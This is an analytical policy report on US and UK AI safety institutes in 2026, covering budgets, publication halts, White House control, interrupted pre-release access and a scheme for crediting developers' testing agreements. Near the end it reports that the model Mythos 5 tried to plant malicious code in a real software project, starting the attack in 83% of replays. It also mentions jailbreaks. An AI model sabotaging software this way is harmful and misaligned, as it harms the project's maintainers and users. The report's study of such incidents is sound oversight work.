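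CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer counted a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which raises the American total to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

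The flat budget is a constraint because there are far more models to test than in 2024, and they are far more capable. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the specialists it needs can easily earn more in private companies. In June, the House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million.

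### The halt in publication

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Trump's new executive order. Hindustan Times attributed this to people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still evaluating models internally. White House officials also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Nobody reported that the agreements had ended.

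The officials may have had an ordinary security reason, since a public report on how well a model attacks computer networks also helps attackers choose which model to use. But the article also describes a struggle over authority, in which some officials believed the order created a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, and resented Cairncross's growing say over it.

The halt in publishing was only partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model, and the centre finished it on 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. The centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, followed later.

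The centre had stopped publishing comparable assessments of American models long before the June instruction required it to. NIST's list of the centre's releases includes no assessment of an American model after that of o1 in December 2024, a month before Biden left office. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a lack of material doesn't explain the gap.

Members of Congress objected. The first letter was dated 26 June, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gave for their questions. In it, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid insecure products.

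On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. (Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall, but also wrote that Fall had resigned.) He was particularly concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, because under Trump's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study this and publish where appropriate.

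Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September. Whether he got one isn't public, but the Commerce Department's record on replies is bad. In *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, October 2026), Zoe Lofgren said the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department, not just CAISI.

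Both Budd and Khanna relied heavily on the assessments of Chinese models to make their case. There seems to be much less political demand for published results on American models, which are the ones the voluntary agreements cover. Readers could see in the 2024 reports that jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for a model tested in 2026 they have to rely on the developer's system card or on the British institute.

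### Anthropic's agreement during the Pentagon dispute

Burns lost his job during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use of its models. The dispute might have ended testing of those models. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of military contracts.

The testing agreement continued anyway, and CAISI renegotiated its terms in May. Transformer reported that in June the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government's export controls took it off the market. Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic while the company tried to get the controls lifted, which took nearly three weeks.

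The dispute and the testing could continue at the same time because different departments were responsible for them. The Pentagon's label concerns what the armed forces buy and does not affect whether another agency may examine a product. Anthropic also had more reason than usual to look cooperative, and the government could not easily give up access to Anthropic's Mythos because it was the model that most alarmed its cyber officials.

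This is strong evidence that access can survive political hostility, because few relationships between a government and an AI developer will be worse than this one was. It is weaker evidence of the company's goodwill, since a company that has lost military business and then had its products placed under export controls may keep sending models to a testing centre because refusing looks dangerous.

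It is also unclear how deep the centre's access remained. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with American closed models whose safeguards were disabled. Ordinary customers can't get such versions, so some American developers were still supplying them to testers in July. But the two institutes did the assessment jointly, and UK AISI may have been the one with access.

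The benefits of the testing are more doubtful. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the export controls, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI had found serious ones in an OpenAI product a year earlier. CAISI may have reported flaws that the developers omitted from the cards. If it didn't, the agreement still provided access but no longer led to fixes.

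### What held and what did not

Political support can affect a testing institute in four ways, and the American centre did not do equally well on all of them:

| | January 2025 to November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tests continued, including on Anthropic's models, and three more developers signed | Held |
| Staff | Two directors left between April and July 2026; much of the technical team stayed on a flat budget | Held in part |
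| Publication | Assessments of Chinese models continued; the list shows none of an American model | Lost for American models |
| Independence | White House officials removed a director, stopped reports and took a share in managing the centre | Weakened |

Access probably held up best because both sides wanted it. Companies get free expert testing and some political cover, and officials get an early look at models that worry them. Neither side has the same interest in publishing the results. A developer rarely gains from a public list of its model's weaknesses, and neither does an administration that wants American AI to dominate.

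The loss of independence is smaller than it may look, because the centre never had much. It has always been part of a department whose head the president can dismiss at will, and no law sets out its duties. It relied on the custom, common in scientific agencies, that politicians leave technical staff alone. The White House broke that custom in April 2026 when it removed Burns.

### Closer to the White House

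In the same month, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to run the centre jointly with his department, a Commerce official told The Information, a technology news site. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. In November two former officials described the reporting arrangement as informal, so the planned move may not have been fully carried out.

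Critics fear that political appointees will alter or quietly drop findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The events of the spring support the critics' fear. Cairncross, who reportedly stopped the publications, is one of the two people the officials would answer to, and White House officials had already removed a director for reasons unrelated to his work.

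Others see a chance for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. It had gained little from being left alone inside the Commerce Department, where its budget hadn't changed in three years and it had little part in the biggest decisions about the models it tested. Kratsios has publicly supported more funding. A test is more likely to have an effect if its findings reach the people who decide on export controls before they decide.

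Moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the White House could give it more influence but make it less candid. Suppose, to use invented rates, that officials act on one in ten of its serious warnings now and would act on one in five after the move. The move would then lead to more action as long as political staff suppressed fewer than half of the warnings. This assumes that they would suppress warnings evenly, which is generous to the move. The warnings most likely to disappear concern companies the administration favours, and nobody outside would notice, because the centre no longer publishes on American models.

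The move should have less effect on fixes, because testers can still tell a developer about a flaw without going through the White House. But it could affect what developers hand over. Testing works best when a company expects to learn about its flaws before anyone punishes it for them, and a company may hesitate to supply a reduced-safeguard model to people who answer to the same officials who can keep it off the market. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators had already complained in August that how the administration restricted models was "ad hoc and unpredictable".

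A published assessment that embarrassed an American developer would give outsiders strong evidence against political interference, as would the appointment of a permanent director with a technical reputation. A larger budget request would support the hopeful reading, as would a decision on a model that officials could trace to one of the centre's tests.

### How long a signature should count

Losing political support affects only an agreement's future benefits. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in 2025, and nothing that happened to CAISI in 2026 undid the fix. An assessor should therefore keep giving credit for past fixes as long as they work, and apply the political discount only to fixes that testers have yet to prompt.

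That discount should be moderate for access. American access lasted through a change of president, two changes to the centre's name and a public feud with one of the signatories, which is a reason not to assume that an agreement is worthless after the next election. But this is one institute and one change of government, and officials took away much of the centre's control over its own affairs in about seven months of 2026. A 25% chance each year that access ends or becomes too shallow to matter seems a reasonable guess, though the evidence is too thin to favour it over 15% or 40%.

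If an agreement is worth 4 units of prevented harm in its first year, again an invented figure, that discount makes it worth 3 units in the second year and 2.25 in the third, a total of 9.25 instead of 12. Over three years, the political risk removes a little under a quarter of the value. The loss is much larger for someone who credits a signature indefinitely, because at this rate the yearly value falls to less than a quarter of its starting level after five years.

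The first American agreements produced two public assessments in under four months and apparently none in the following two years. Assessors should therefore be stricter about benefits that depend on publication, and count only reports that already exist.

The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 also deserve less credit because the government can now get access to the same models through the renegotiated terms and Trump's executive order. If the two companies would now be giving that access anyway, signing in 2024 brought it forward by about two years. The order leaves out biological and chemical testing, so the 2024 signatures may still be making a difference there.

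An assessor can avoid most of this guesswork by giving credit one model at a time. A company would get credit based on a forecast only in the first year after signing. After that, it has to show that it gave testers an unreleased model within the past year, how much access they had, and for how long.

Obernolte's bill would lower the risk of losing access by writing the centre into law, which Transformer argued would insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. If a law cut the yearly chance of losing access from 25% to 10%, the same agreement would be worth about 10.8 units over three years, a gain of roughly 1.6, and Congress would deserve much of the credit for that gain. As described, though, the bill would not oblige developers to hand over models, so access would still depend on the companies.

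## Claude Mythos 5.1 and the interruption of British access

British access to unreleased models turned out to depend on the White House as well as the developers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Similar US organisations did get the model.

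Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences, relaxed its safeguards, and supplied it only to vetted customers. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad.

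Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested beforehand. The Cabinet Office pointed to that test after the Mythos 5.1 story broke, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the story in the Commons, the prime minister said AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them. Neither response explained why UK AISI had received Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

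The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. This does not establish who decided on the restriction. Restricted US releases had not always excluded British testers, since UK AISI was running the previous model, Mythos 5, in late July, a few weeks after Anthropic restored it to a limited group of approved US organisations.

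### The American limits that came first

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. According to a news report on the website of Representative Liccardo's office, the order relied on a power over exports of technology that officials believe a foreign military or spy agency could obtain.

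The government gave no official explanation at the time. According to a Russian-language summary, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times later reported that officials had acted after discovering a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. He argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but not uniquely so.

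A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had received both models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). But the order also covered British testers, so while it was in force Anthropic could not lawfully have given them access, even if it wanted to. The government lifted the controls by 30 June. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Fable 5 returned to wide release, while Mythos 5 went back only to the approved American group.

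Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which organisations got early access to their restricted models. In July, according to a CNBC report relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), both lists began to need government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

By August, before Mythos 5.1 came out, officials in both countries were worried that access could be interrupted. A group of US senators warned that the government could restrict access at any time, without notice and under unpublished requirements. Allies might then question whether American systems would be "reliably available when needed" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In London, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, the Financial Times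 reported.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. It concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all launched two days before the report. Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company replied to a request for confirmation.

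A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Astra, or with the two Anthropic models that UK AISI saw before their release in June. One possible explanation is that the US government insisted on testing first, and British testers missed out only when a launch followed too soon after the American review. But telling a developer in a hurry to wait for that review has almost the same effect as a ban on British testing.

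| Model | Release | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, after the White House request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Under test by 12 October; start date not given |
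| GPT-6.2 Astra | Two weeks before the December range results | Not stated |

It is less clear whether a request from Washington also explains the interruption of British access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, but the Financial Times reported only that some British officials suspected this, and Anthropic declined to comment. The June order, the approval of partner lists and Anthropic's own reference to coordinating with the government all support the suspicion. The main evidence against it is the Astra test, in which OpenAI gave British testers a model rated "Critical" for cyber ability that same week, though Washington may have treated Anthropic more strictly after the events of June. There seems to be about a three in four chance that the US government's wishes decided the matter.

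On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, cites reports by Bloomberg and The Telegraph that the US had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. The announcement restored UK AISI's wider access, although ministers had never confirmed that it had been lost.

There is less evidence that testing resumed in practice. Narayan said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and named Gemini 4 Argon, but Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. UK AISI later published results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after that model's release, which would have been long enough to run the tests without early access.

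Anthropic and UK AISI were still working together. On 23 October they published their analyses of the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the transcript and found that it began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. They cooperated in detail on a difficult subject, but the work concerned a model released in June.

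### Who loses the credit

UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, so there was no test that could have prevented harm, and the formula gives zero credit regardless of who stopped the testing. Deciding who is responsible for the missing benefit takes a separate calculation.

In the earlier invented example, a developer and an institute together prevent 4 units of harm, and each gets 2 under the Shapley value. If a government joins as a third party and blocks the test, the three together prevent nothing. The three could arrive in six orders. The government does damage only in the two orders where it comes last, after the developer and institute have produced their 4 units, so its average is −4 × 2/6, or about −1.33. The developer adds 4 units in only one order (after the institute and before the government), so it gets about 0.67. The institute also gets about 0.67, and the three shares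 add up to zero.

This division of blame is odd because the developer's share falls from 2 units to 0.67 although it behaved no differently. The method averages over hypothetical orders of arrival, but the real order is known here, because Anthropic and UK AISI had worked together for years before the White House stepped in. Assigning the full loss of 4 units to the government makes more sense. The developer and the institute would then each keep 2 units on paper, and the total would still be zero. But an assessor shouldn't report the developer's 2 units alone, because they represent harm that nobody prevented.

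The developer should therefore get no credit and no penalty for a single model whose test a government blocks. The government's penalty also depends on how good its own review was. If American testers had an even chance of finding the same flaw, the penalty for blocking the British test would be 2 units instead of 4. But CAISI has apparently published no assessment of an American model since December 2024, so an American review can't replace the public results, or the warnings that Britain's cyber agency bases on them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

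The calculation assumes that the developer had no choice, which was true in June but less clearly so in September. A company can refuse a request, though Anthropic had reason to think refusing would bring another order. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a polite refusal would have saved the British test without further consequences. The developer is then responsible for 0.8 of the 4 units, and the government for the other 3.2. OpenAI may deserve a slightly larger share for its September models, since the government had not taken OpenAI's products off the market that summer.

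### Judging a willingness that a company can't act on

A developer that wants to skip a test could use a government request as an excuse, so a developer's statements of support for testing are weak evidence. An assessor should look for conduct that would have been hard to fake.

Anthropic's record before September is good. It gave UK AISI access to Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of which it never offered to the general public. Because it shared those two restricted models, Anthropic would have a weaker case for arguing that Mythos 5.1 fell outside its 2023 pledge for lack of a public release.

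A developer that is blocked from giving testers access can still be open about what happened. Anthropic said publicly that only American organisations had Mythos 5.1, and evidently told UK AISI the same, but it didn't say whether the government had asked for that limit. It may not have been free to. A company that could say it had offered access and been told by officials to wait would remove most of the doubt about its own part. The strongest evidence will be how soon British testers get the next restricted model, how long they have it, and whether they get it with reduced safeguards.

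A developer's willingness to provide access should count in forecasts even when it earns no credit for a blocked test. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Washington permits British access to a given model, and that a willing developer then provides it 90% of the time and a reluctant one 30%. If each test is worth 4 units, the expected value of testing the next model is about 2.5 units for the willing developer and 0.8 for the reluctant one. The September block would have stopped both developers' tests, so it reveals little about how they differ, and that difference will matter a good deal once the block ends.

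An assessor should also measure the interruption by the number of models it affected rather than by its length. It lasted about six weeks, but several models launched in that time. Of the five September releases in the table, UK AISI is known to have had pre-release access only to Astra.

### What a British law could compel

The governing Labour Party had already promised a law in its manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, complained in December 2025 that no bill had appeared. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*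 (2025) records. That approach works better for a hospital's diagnostic software than for a model that anyone who obtains it can use to attack networks.

MPs returned to the subject in September 2026. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, his committee was already annoyed with UK AISI after waiting almost two months for a reply about a meeting. On 22 September the committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence and listed mandatory pre-release testing among its possible questions. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne the next day that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to a bill. Politico published its report on 24 September.

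The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence and stay separate from the regulator. This could help the institute, because its testers depend on good relations with the companies and would not also have to punish them.

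The main obstacle, which the committee also acknowledged, is that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. In April, Farrell (2026) argued in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that Britain had excellent testers but lacked the enforcement powers that the European Union could use.

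Such a condition would have applied to the September models, Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. These were general releases, so their developers would have had to give UK AISI time with them or launch late in Britain. The White House request would then have cost American companies British sales, which a voluntary agreement can't do. Nobody in Britain could buy Mythos 5.1, however, so a rule tied to British sales would not have covered it, even though security officials worry most about models of that kind.

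Parliament also could not override an American export order. Under the terms imposed in June, a company that obeyed a British demand for access would have broken American law, and it would almost certainly have left the British market instead. British companies and public bodies would then have lost the model too, including for defending their own networks. Parliament would find it just as hard to reach prototypes that a company uses only inside its American offices, although a regulator could ask for evidence about how the company trained and contained a model before allowing its sale.

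Parliament could also more easily compel a company to deliver a model than to provide the help that makes a test useful, such as the special configurations and frequent meetings behind the 2025 fixes. A reluctant company could meet a legal duty by handing over the finished product with brief instructions. Parliament could require access to reduced-safeguard models and reasoning text, but it would struggle to make engineers volunteer important details.

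A statute would therefore bring a limited gain. For the willing developer, the chance of access is 63% (90% of 70%). Suppose that 3 of the 4 units come from models on sale in Britain and 1 from restricted models. If a law raised the chance of access to 85% for the first group and left the second unchanged, the expected value would rise from about 2.5 units to 3.2. The gain would be larger for a reluctant developer, because the law would give it a motive it lacked. But either developer would get less credit, since giving access would no longer be voluntary.

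Britain is also seeking an international agreement, which could deal with the American veto more directly. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. One of its principles would let independent experts assess how well companies manage risks, and he offered UK AISI's help, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). The White House could sign a promise not to withhold models from allied testers, but Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, and a later president could abandon the promise.

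On the day he announced that access would continue, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British statute would not guarantee permanent access either, because the models would still come from companies that must obey American export orders.
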